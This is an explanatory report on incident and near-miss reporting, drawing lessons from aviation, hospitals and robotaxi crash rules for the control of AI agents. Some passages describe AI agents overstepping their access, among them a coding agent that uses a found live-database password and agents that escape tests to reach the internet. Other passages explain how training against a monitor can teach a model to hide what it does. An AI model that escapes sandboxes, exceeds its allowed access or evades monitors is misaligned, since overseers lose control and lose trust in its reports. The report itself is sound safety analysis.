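The FAA removed that part of the route from its charts about six weeks after the collision. It also cut arrivals at the airport from 36 to 30 an hour, AP reported. After its investigation, the NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

The NTSB grades the response to each recommendation and decides when to close it. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gives two examples. The NTSB had urged the FAA to close part of a route when certain runways were in use. The FAA went further, so the NTSB graded its response "Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action". The NTSB graded the FAA's plan for a replacement route "Open—Acceptable Response" because the FAA had agreed to the work but not finished it.

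In September 2026, the NTSB called the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). This rating can mean that the FAA disagreed, offered an alternative that the NTSB thought inadequate, or acted too slowly (French version, Shepardson, *Selon le NTSB américain, un tiers des réponses de la FAA*).

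The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots of nearby traffic. The NTSB has pressed the FAA to require it since 2008, according to The Air Current. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA replied that existing requirements were adequate. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said in July 2026 that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The House and Senate have each passed a safety bill but haven't agreed on a final version.

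A grade of "unacceptable" is the NTSB's opinion, and the FAA has to consider costs that the NTSB does not, such as the roughly $50,000 per aircraft that American Airlines spent to install the equipment. The other 22 responses may not be complete either. But the public can see from the grades which recommendations remain open and why. The controllers' proposal had no such status, so the FAA could ignore it without explanation.

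A later National Academies study found that the FAA had not consistently evaluated whether its corrective actions worked, according to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*.

### Closing a finding

An AI company can avoid losing a warning in this way by treating every finding as open until someone has completed these steps:

1. Name one owner, a specific fix and a deadline. The owner needs the authority and budget to make the change.
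2. Answer in writing. The owner can accept the proposed fix, offer another or refuse, but must give a reason.
3. Replay the recorded incident to see whether the new safeguard would have caught it.
4. Accept any remaining risk in writing. A named executive signs, and the acceptance expires on a set date or when the company changes the model.
5. Check again later, using new data from routine operation.
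6. Have someone other than the owner close the finding.

The last rule copies the NTSB, which doesn't let the FAA grade its own responses.

The hypothetical near miss with the coding agent shows why one event may need more than one owner. The agent had found the password for a live database, and the engineer approved its command because the approval window showed only its first line.

| | Company using the agent | Agent's vendor |
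|---|---|---|
| Fix | Remove live passwords from files the agent can read | Show the full command and the database it will change |
| Owner | Head of data engineering | Product manager for the agent |
| Deadline | Two days | 30 days |
| Replay | Restart the agent at the point where it lost its connection | Show the command to reviewers after 60 harmless ones |
| Remaining risk | The agent finds a password somewhere else | A tired reviewer still approves |
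| Later check | After three months, search again for exposed passwords | Insert staged dangerous commands every month |

The company has to decide whether to keep using the agent during the 30 days before the vendor's fix arrives. If it keeps using the agent, the executive who signs off on the risk might require a second person to approve every deletion.

A company should also check that the safeguards work before it restarts an agent. Shortly before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI resumed its tests with extra protections, and its agents reached the internet again the next day. According to the National Law Review, the federal *Key Practices* now advise developers to rebuild from verified copies of the model and its software, then confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits, permissions and shutdown controls work. They also call for an after-action report and a written record of the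 decision to restart and the risk accepted.

### Replaying the incident

The NTSB's simulations of the Washington collision show that replaying an accident can expose a plausible fix as inadequate. The jet's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact. It did not tell the pilots to climb or descend because its designers had disabled those instructions below 900 feet to avoid false alarms.

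In the simulation, the newer version of the system warned the crew about eight seconds earlier, but it has the same altitude cutoff and still gave no instruction to maneuver. When the investigators lowered the cutoff to 300 feet, the risk of a near midair collision fell by more than 90 percent. They separately found that ADS-B In could have alerted the crew 59 seconds before impact.

For an AI agent, the first part of the replay should be to run the new monitor on the recorded trajectory and note the step at which it raises an alarm, as OpenAI did with its new monitors after the Hugging Face breach. The alarm needs to come before the agent sends the data.

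But a recording can't show what the agent would have done if the safeguard had stopped it. A persistent agent may try another route when a command is blocked, so the engineers should also restart the agent from the recorded context, in a sealed copy of the environment, with the safeguard running.

They should then vary the details. A rule that blocks only the server the agent contacted will pass a replay of the original incident but fail as soon as the agent picks a different server. Finally, they need to run the safeguard on ordinary tasks. A filter that stops every outside connection would pass all the earlier tests, but staff who can't do their work will soon ask someone to switch it off.

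### When the fix is more training

A developer may want to fix the model itself by training it on its own incidents. The obvious method, penalizing every run that the monitor flags, can teach the model to hide the behavior, because the penalty depends on the monitor detecting it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose a model breaks a safety limit in 100 out of 10,000 attempts, and the monitor flags 90 of these. The flagged attempts lose points, but the other 10 keep their full score if they completed the task. Training therefore rewards breaking the limit in ways the monitor doesn't recognize.

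The result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Per 10,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that break the limit | 100 | 40 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 4 |
| Missed by the monitor | 10 | 36 |

The company's dashboard would show a 96 percent drop in alerts, but the behavior would have fallen by only 60 percent, and undetected cases would have more than tripled. OpenAI found this kind of effect in its earlier research on penalizing reasoning traces.

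If an agent earned a high score by breaking out of its test environment, training may already have reinforced that behavior. Adding the transcript to the next model's training data could make this worse, because a model that learns to predict the transcript also learns how to break out.

The *Key Practices* address this under the name "training-safe recovery". After an incident during training, the developer should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behavior that led to the incident nor makes future misbehavior harder to detect. In practice, a developer could:

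- close the route the agent used before resuming training
- discard the scores from the affected runs, and return to a checkpoint from before they influenced the model
- keep at least one monitor out of the training process, so that the model never learns to avoid it
- create new tasks that are impossible to complete, and reward the model for stopping and reporting the problem
- save the original incident for testing

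Returning to an earlier checkpoint can waste weeks of expensive computing, and the developer may not know when the behavior began. Never training against the behavior would also be a mistake, because the model would keep the same tendencies and only outer safeguards would keep it from acting on them. Rewarding good behavior on new tasks seems the most promising option. It could still fail if the model learns to recognize those tasks, so the developer should also look for the behavior in ordinary work.

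### How aviation passes on a lesson

NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards and also publishes a monthly ASRS bulletin, *CALLBACK*, with anonymous excerpts from pilots' reports. Anyone can read it for free, so a private pilot can learn from an airline crew's mistake.

An NTSB recommendation carries more weight than an ASRS alert because it is public and names the organization that should act. Federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer an NTSB recommendation in writing. ASRS alerts are faster, but recipients don't have to reply.

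The people involved in a close call may not hear about it. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near midair collision or a collision-avoidance alert while the relevant data still exists. It also asked for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database showing where they happen. An AI developer could likewise tell an outside organization when an agent tried and failed to enter that organization's systems, even if the attempt did no damage.

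### Exchanges for AI

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, published a proposal in 2026 for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted it, mainly for security incidents. Member organizations would share their findings, and the exchange might later publish some of them with advice on defenses.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, already shares information among its members but takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists three categories of information, which are vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An incident in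 which an agent breaks its limits without an attacker could involve a vulnerability or a dangerous capability, but control incidents and near misses have no category of their own.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Organizations that join, with governments and standards bodies as observers | Findings, mainly from AI security incidents | Proposal, open for comment in August 2026 |
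| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Operating |
| Voluntary reports to NIST and NSA | Mainly organizations that train or test agents | Control incidents and near misses, with an explanation of the agent's actions | Requested in October 2026 |
| NIST's incident management community | Interested organizations and experts | New problems and lessons learned | Planned, with no deadline |
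| NIST's Task Group 8 | Organizations that develop or test highly capable agents | Ways to monitor, contain and respond to agents | Planned, with no deadline |

MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to study what information-sharing guidance is needed for AI. So far, the federal plans are clearer about what companies should send the government than about what the government will send back. A regular bulletin like *CALLBACK* would be a cheap way to start returning information to companies.

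In his CircleID article, Accascina mainly criticizes SAFE for lacking a neutral public host like NASA. The proposal would let governments and standards bodies join only as "non-controlling observers", and it gives no role to any international public institution. He worries that the founding members will define what counts as an incident before anyone else has a say. He compares this to the body that manages internet domain names, which grew out of a US government plan in 1998 and took until 2016 to gain broad international legitimacy.

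There is a reasonable case for industry going first, and Accascina makes part of it. The proposal appeared a week after the alliance formed, much faster than governments could have agreed on one, and he thinks its drafters should keep building. He wants public institutions to help design the categories, data formats and tests and to help distribute the lessons, but he does not want governments to have a veto or access to confidential reports. The Linux Foundation's nonprofit status also makes it more neutral than any single AI company would be, although it relies on companies for funding.

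This compromise would settle who sets the categories, but it wouldn't solve the problem of trust in a dispute. If a large member wanted to keep an embarrassing finding secret, for example, SAFE would still need someone independent of its members to decide.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Accascina proposes "reports confidential, lessons public" as the default. Exceptions should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it wouldn't have the final say on publication.

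Security is the best reason to make exceptions. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker, and some weaknesses in AI models are hard to fix quickly. Other agents may also read what companies publish, as the agents in the Hugging Face case read the research paper about their test. A public description of a monitor's blind spots could help such agents evade it.

But this usually justifies withholding only the details of a lesson. Other companies can learn what to check from a warning such as "agents with access to a shared package server can use it to exchange messages", which doesn't include the commands. If the warning were withheld, anyone who runs a downloadable model and doesn't belong to an exchange wouldn't receive it. Failures in their systems could eventually harm the exchange's members too.

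Companies also want to protect their trade secrets and reputations. Trade secrets can justify removing details of a training method, which most readers don't need to prevent the same failure. Fear of embarrassment is a much weaker reason to withhold a lesson, although it affects whether companies take part.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and rivals who discuss future products or release dates in an information exchange could violate it. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical information about threats is very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning should apply to most reports of agent failures. It is less likely to cover an agreement among developers to delay their next models until they have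 all fixed a shared flaw, so they would need legal advice or government approval first.

Antitrust concerns are also a reason to publish more, since a closed exchange could give its members an advantage over smaller competitors. The workshop slides raise a different legal problem, which is that voluntarily sharing information might accidentally trigger a duty to report it. Regulators could prevent this by stating which information sharing does not count as official notice.

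A workable policy might look like this:

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard, how to detect it and how to fix it | Everyone | Once affected companies have had time to act, and after 90 days at most unless an independent reviewer extends the limit |
| Working attack methods and gaps in monitoring | Those who can fix them | Immediately |
| The reporter's name | The host only | Until the host has finished asking questions |
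| The company's name | Everyone, if the event affected outsiders; otherwise the host only | With the published lesson |
| Numbers of reports, alerts and withheld lessons | Everyone | Every three months |

Publishing a lesson doesn't guarantee that the right people will read it. The Army, for example, did not routinely use safety data that the FAA had made public. An AI exchange should therefore send each important lesson directly to the organizations it is likely to affect, ask what they have done about it, and follow up with those that don't answer.

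## Judging whether the system works

A company needs to know whether its reporting and monitoring system prevents failures. The number of reports is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor measure of safety because it also depends on how willing people are to report.

### More reports, same danger

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a company has 1,000 near misses in a year and staff report 10 percent of them, so it receives 100 reports. The company then shortens the form and promises not to punish honest mistakes. The next year it again has 1,000 near misses, but staff report 20 percent, so it receives 200 reports. Someone who looked only at the report count might think the danger had doubled, when only the reporting had changed. If the number of near misses had fallen to 600, the company would still have received 120 reports,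 20 percent more than in the first year.

The number of near-miss reports can rise sharply. In Pennsylvania, reports of near misses involving barcode checks on medication rose by more than 2,700 percent in the 12 years from January 2005, according to Magee, Miller and colleagues. Many US hospitals were introducing barcode scanners in those years, so there were more checks to report on. In Arkansas, 45 hospitals raised near-miss reports by 47 percent with a campaign to encourage reporting, according to American Data Network's *How 45 Hospitals Increased Near Miss Reports by 47%*. Neither figure measures whether patients became safer.

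### Estimating what nobody saw

Two separate ways of finding events can help estimate how many both of them missed. Suppose that in one month automated monitoring finds 80 near misses, staff report 60, and 20 appear in both lists. Staff therefore reported 20 of the 80 events that monitoring found, or 25 percent. If they also reported 25 percent of all events, their 60 reports imply a total of 240:

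80 × 60 ÷ 20 = 240

The two lists contain 120 different events (80 + 60 − 20), so half of the estimated total of 240 are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Because only 20 events are on both lists, chance alone leaves a range of very roughly 170 to 310 for the total.

The estimate assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that staff are equally likely to report an event whether or not monitoring found it. This is often false, because some events are easy for both channels to detect. In the invented example below, each channel finds most of the obvious events and very few of the subtle ones.

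| | Actual events | Found by monitoring | Reported by staff | In both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 70 | 50 | 35 |
| Subtle | 300 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 80 | 60 | 35 |

The formula now gives about 137 events, when there were 400. But if staff don't report events the monitor has already flagged, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high. It helps to record whether each reporter had seen an alert first.

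Both lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition, and someone has to match the entries correctly. Even then, the method can't account for events that neither channel could have found, such as those in runs that kept no logs.

Some hazards are much easier to capture in reports than others. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA. Most reports came through one main system, but at least 10 others contributed. Bird strikes usually leave physical evidence, such as a dent or a carcass, so they are easier to notice than an AI agent's near miss, which may leave only a log entry.

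### What hospitals missed

Another way to check a reporting system is to find harmful events independently and see whether the system recorded them. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this with hospitals. Its *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) estimated from a review of medical records that a quarter of Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 were harmed during their stay.

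The 770 patients in the sample experienced 299 harmful events. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered surveys about 266 of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals' incident reports and other surveillance systems had missed 49 percent of the events, and for another 16 percent the answer was unclear. Staff hadn't considered the event to be harm in 46 percent of the missed cases, and recording it wasn't standard practice in 18 percent.

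Hospitals investigated few of the patient harm events they captured and made improvements after even fewer, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of the 94 events hospitals had clearly captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to outside authorities, but they reported only five.

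An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that those systems captured 14 percent of events. TechTarget treats the difference as an improvement. That may be partly right, but the earlier study counted only incident reports, while the later one also counted other kinds of surveillance. Both studies may overstate the share of events that hospitals capture, because medical records contain only what someone wrote down.

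An assessor could run the same test on an AI developer by having people read a random sample of old trajectories and checking whether the company's incident records include the deviations they find. The assessor could also ask staff why they left events out, since a narrow definition of harm explained many of the gaps in hospital reporting.

In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), the safety researcher Macrae argued that hospitals gained so little from incident reporting, which had worked in aviation, because they copied the forms and databases without the investigators who act on reports. Airlines treat a report, which is brief and often inaccurate, as a prompt to investigate. Health services instead collected huge numbers of reports and tried to analyze them as data. England's national system held 1.7 million reports, and about a fifth of them concerned falls, which hospitals could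 have counted in other ways.

Macrae also objected to using report numbers to measure safety. A decline in reports may mean that a hazard has gone away, or that people have become used to it or tired of reporting it. He considered biased reporting useful for learning, because staff who hear about a hazard look for it and find more cases. His article does not test a different system, but the HHS OIG findings fit his argument well.

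### Whether aviation's programs reduced the danger

There is fairly good evidence that flight data monitoring reduces deviations. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the rate of unstable approaches in a program pooling business jet data fell from 12.8 percent in 2006 to 4.5 percent in 2009. The group was growing, so some of the drop could have come from new members who already flew more carefully. A later Foundation article reported only a slight decline from year to year, but a clear one when analysts grouped operators by how long they had been in the program. This comparison is more convincing, though operators that stay in a voluntary program may also care more about safety.

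Between July 2006 and November 2010, pilots in one fleet of Learjet 60s received quarterly reports on how often they exceeded limits, and the rates fell significantly in response. But feedback doesn't fix everything. Darby (2013) reported that although unstable approaches among the business jets reached a six-year low in 2011, pilots still often failed to break them off.

It is much harder to show that these programs prevented accidents. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of the US government and industry, estimated that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. Airlines also installed better terrain-warning equipment and changed their training in those years, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from monitoring or voluntary reporting.

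The effect of ASRS is even harder to isolate, and its own data can't measure it. The FAA explains that some people have never heard of ASRS, others report only what they consider serious, and some file mainly for the protection it offers. It advises against using the reports to measure trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards. NASA gives similar warnings. The number of reports about a problem gives only a minimum for how often it occurs. A fairer test of ASRS is how often its alerts lead someone to remove a hazard.

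NASA once tried to measure the rates directly by surveying a sample of pilots about their recent flights. *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (National Academies, 2009) compares this method to the way governments estimate unreported crime. But the answers were unreliable. According to the National Academies, pilots reported 928 landings while another aircraft was on or crossing the runway, but about 20 pilots accounted for more than half of these, and one reported 100. The review concluded that nobody should use the survey to measure rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

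A company that surveys its engineers about near misses could have the same problem. It should ask about the past week or two and check any extreme answers against the logs.

### Seven times the crashes, or better sensors?

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with driving automation. Its order covers driver assistance, in which a person must keep watching the road, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions. A crash may have to be reported if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

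The agency has amended the order three times. The 2023 version added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes, according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023). The 2025 version dropped the one-day deadline for the worst crashes. Companies now have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag deploys, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash that leads to a tow also counts.

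Lesser crashes involving automated driving systems go in a separate monthly report. It covers crashes likely to cause more than $1,000 in damage, and those with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A change in the totals after June 2025 could reflect the new reporting rules rather than safer cars.

The data can't be used to rank manufacturers either. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies with better data links to their cars may report more crashes, and that the totals aren't adjusted for how far the cars drove. The invented example below shows how misleading such a ranking can be.

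| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 200 million | 50 million |
| Actual qualifying crashes | 100 | 50 |
| Share the company learns about | 84% | 24% |
| Crashes reported | 84 | 12 |
| Actual crashes per 10 million miles | 5 | 10 |

The number of reported incidents can be a misleading measure of safety. Company A reports seven times as many crashes as Company B, but its cars crash half as often per mile. Similarly, if a regulator ranked AI developers by the number of incidents they reported, the company with the best monitoring could look the most dangerous because it detects more of its incidents.

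NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the crash-reporting order as an early-warning system not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency expects 9,574 submissions a year, including about 9,100 initial crash reports and 450 updates. It credits the reports on driver assistance with informing numerous investigations, which is a better sign of usefulness than the number of reports.

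Some members of the public asked NHTSA to require near-miss reports, mileage data or independent verification. NHTSA declined, mainly because of the extra work for companies and the delay that verification would cause. Those are reasonable grounds for keeping the first report short, but weaker ones for not collecting mileage, which a company could send once a year. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and says that process may give the public another chance to comment.

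### A report on time with the worst part missing

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff tried to show officials the full video, but connection problems interrupted some of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators.

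California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024, the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

Cruise's car had recorded the event, staff had noticed it within hours, and the first report arrived on time. A regulator who checked only those things would have found no fault. An assessor should therefore compare a sample of a company's reports with the original recordings to see whether the reports omit what a regulator would most want to know.

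### Do near misses predict disasters?

In 1931, H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, wrote that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent a proportionate number of large ones. The figure is still in use. Sentact's *How to Encourage Near-Miss Reporting in Hospitals* (2026), an article from a software vendor, cites an estimate from "some safety models" that near misses can occur up to 300 times before a similar problem harms someone.

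Later researchers couldn't find Heinrich's original records, so nobody can check his ratio. We also have no reason to expect the same ratio for every hazard, since touching a high-voltage line is far more likely to kill someone than tripping on a carpet.

US workplace figures are also evidence against a fixed ratio of injuries to deaths. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 8.9 per 100 full-time workers in 1992 to 2.8 in 2019, a drop of 69 percent. Deaths at work fell from 6,217 to 5,333, or 14 percent. The workforce grew, so the risk of death per worker fell by more than 14 percent, but by much less than 69 percent. Some of the fall in recorded injuries may come from changes in recording rules and from underreporting.

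Rates of minor injuries, such as slips and cuts, do not measure the risk of an explosion, so relying on them to judge safety can be dangerous. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its refining processes were safe.

The narrower claim that some near misses have the same causes as serious accidents has better support. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of railway events in the UK. Only three of the 21 types of cause occurred in significantly different proportions among near misses, events that caused damage, and events that injured or killed people. This is one study of one industry, and the sample may have been too small to detect other differences. In a study of near-miss reporting for the US Defense Department, Nana, Schleeter and colleagues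 (2025) wrote only that near misses "may help" reveal warning signs they share with accidents.

The narrower claim is enough to justify collecting near misses if people sort them by cause. The thousands of close calls before the Washington collision were useful warnings because they involved the same airspace and the same kinds of aircraft, not because there were so many. An AI developer can learn little from 300 misdirected emails about the risk that an agent will steal a model's weights, but much more from three blocked attempts to reach an outside server.

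An assessor can test the link between near misses and incidents by taking last year's incidents and looking for earlier near misses with the same cause. If 12 of 20 incidents had one, the company had a chance to prevent more than half. But hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, so the assessor should also count how often the same kind of near miss was not followed by an incident.

### The assessor's checklist

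No single measure can show that a reporting system works, and a company can manipulate any one measure. The six below are harder to manipulate together, especially if the assessor draws the samples.

| Measure | What to calculate | How a company could game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Median and longest time from an event to the moment a person recognizes it | Start the clock at the first alert, or stop searching old logs | Take the times from original logs and victims' records |
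| Share found internally | Incidents the company found before an outsider told it, divided by all known incidents | Make it hard for outsiders to complain, or add many trivial incidents | Search public databases and complaints, and calculate severe incidents separately |
| Near misses per incident | Near misses divided by incidents, for each type of failure | Collect trivial reports, or relabel incidents as near misses | Reclassify a random sample |
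| Fixes verified | Share of findings whose fix passed a later test by someone other than its owner | Choose easy fixes, or close hard cases without one | Repeat some of the tests, starting with the most serious findings |
| Repeat failures | Share of incidents with a cause the company had marked as fixed | Describe each recurrence as a new problem | Have an outsider group the incidents by cause |
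| Reporters' trust | Share of staff who say they would report their own mistake | Let managers run the survey, or leave out contractors | Run an anonymous survey and interview people who have left |

Searching for missed events can make an honest company look worse on time to detection. Suppose a company finds 10 events in a year, each within a day, and then searches its old logs and finds five more that went unnoticed for 70 days. Its average detection time rises from a day or less to about 24 days. The assessor should report events found by such searches separately, so that companies have no reason to avoid searching.

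The share of incidents that a company finds itself is most useful when it covers only incidents that outsiders could have noticed. Including near misses inside the company's own network would push the share close to 100 percent, however many the company overlooked. Discoveries by monitors should also be counted separately from those by staff, who may notice failures that monitors miss.

A high number of near misses per incident can mean that safeguards are working and people are reporting, or that managers have set a quota. NASP's *Reporting near misses* warns that workers may meet their quota as soon as possible and then ignore a more dangerous event. A low number is ambiguous too, so the assessor should look at the trend in each type of failure along with an estimate of the share of near misses that people report.

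A company that counts closed findings as successes can include some whose fixes were never verified, or never made. For example, HHS OIG recommended that hospital inspectors give priority to holding hospitals accountable for patient harm, and its public tracker now lists that recommendation as "Closed Unimplemented".

Trust is the hardest item to measure, but there is some evidence on what affects it. In a random sample of 500 nursing home nurses, the average willingness to report medication near misses was 1.79 on a scale from 0 to 3, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Predictors of nursing home nurses' willingness to report medication near-misses*. A non-punitive climate and trust in managers were among the strongest predictors, although the model explained only 19 percent of the variation. Because people may not do what they say they would, the assessor can compare the survey with behavior by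 checking how many people who reported a mistake once have since reported another, and whether any were disciplined after the first report.
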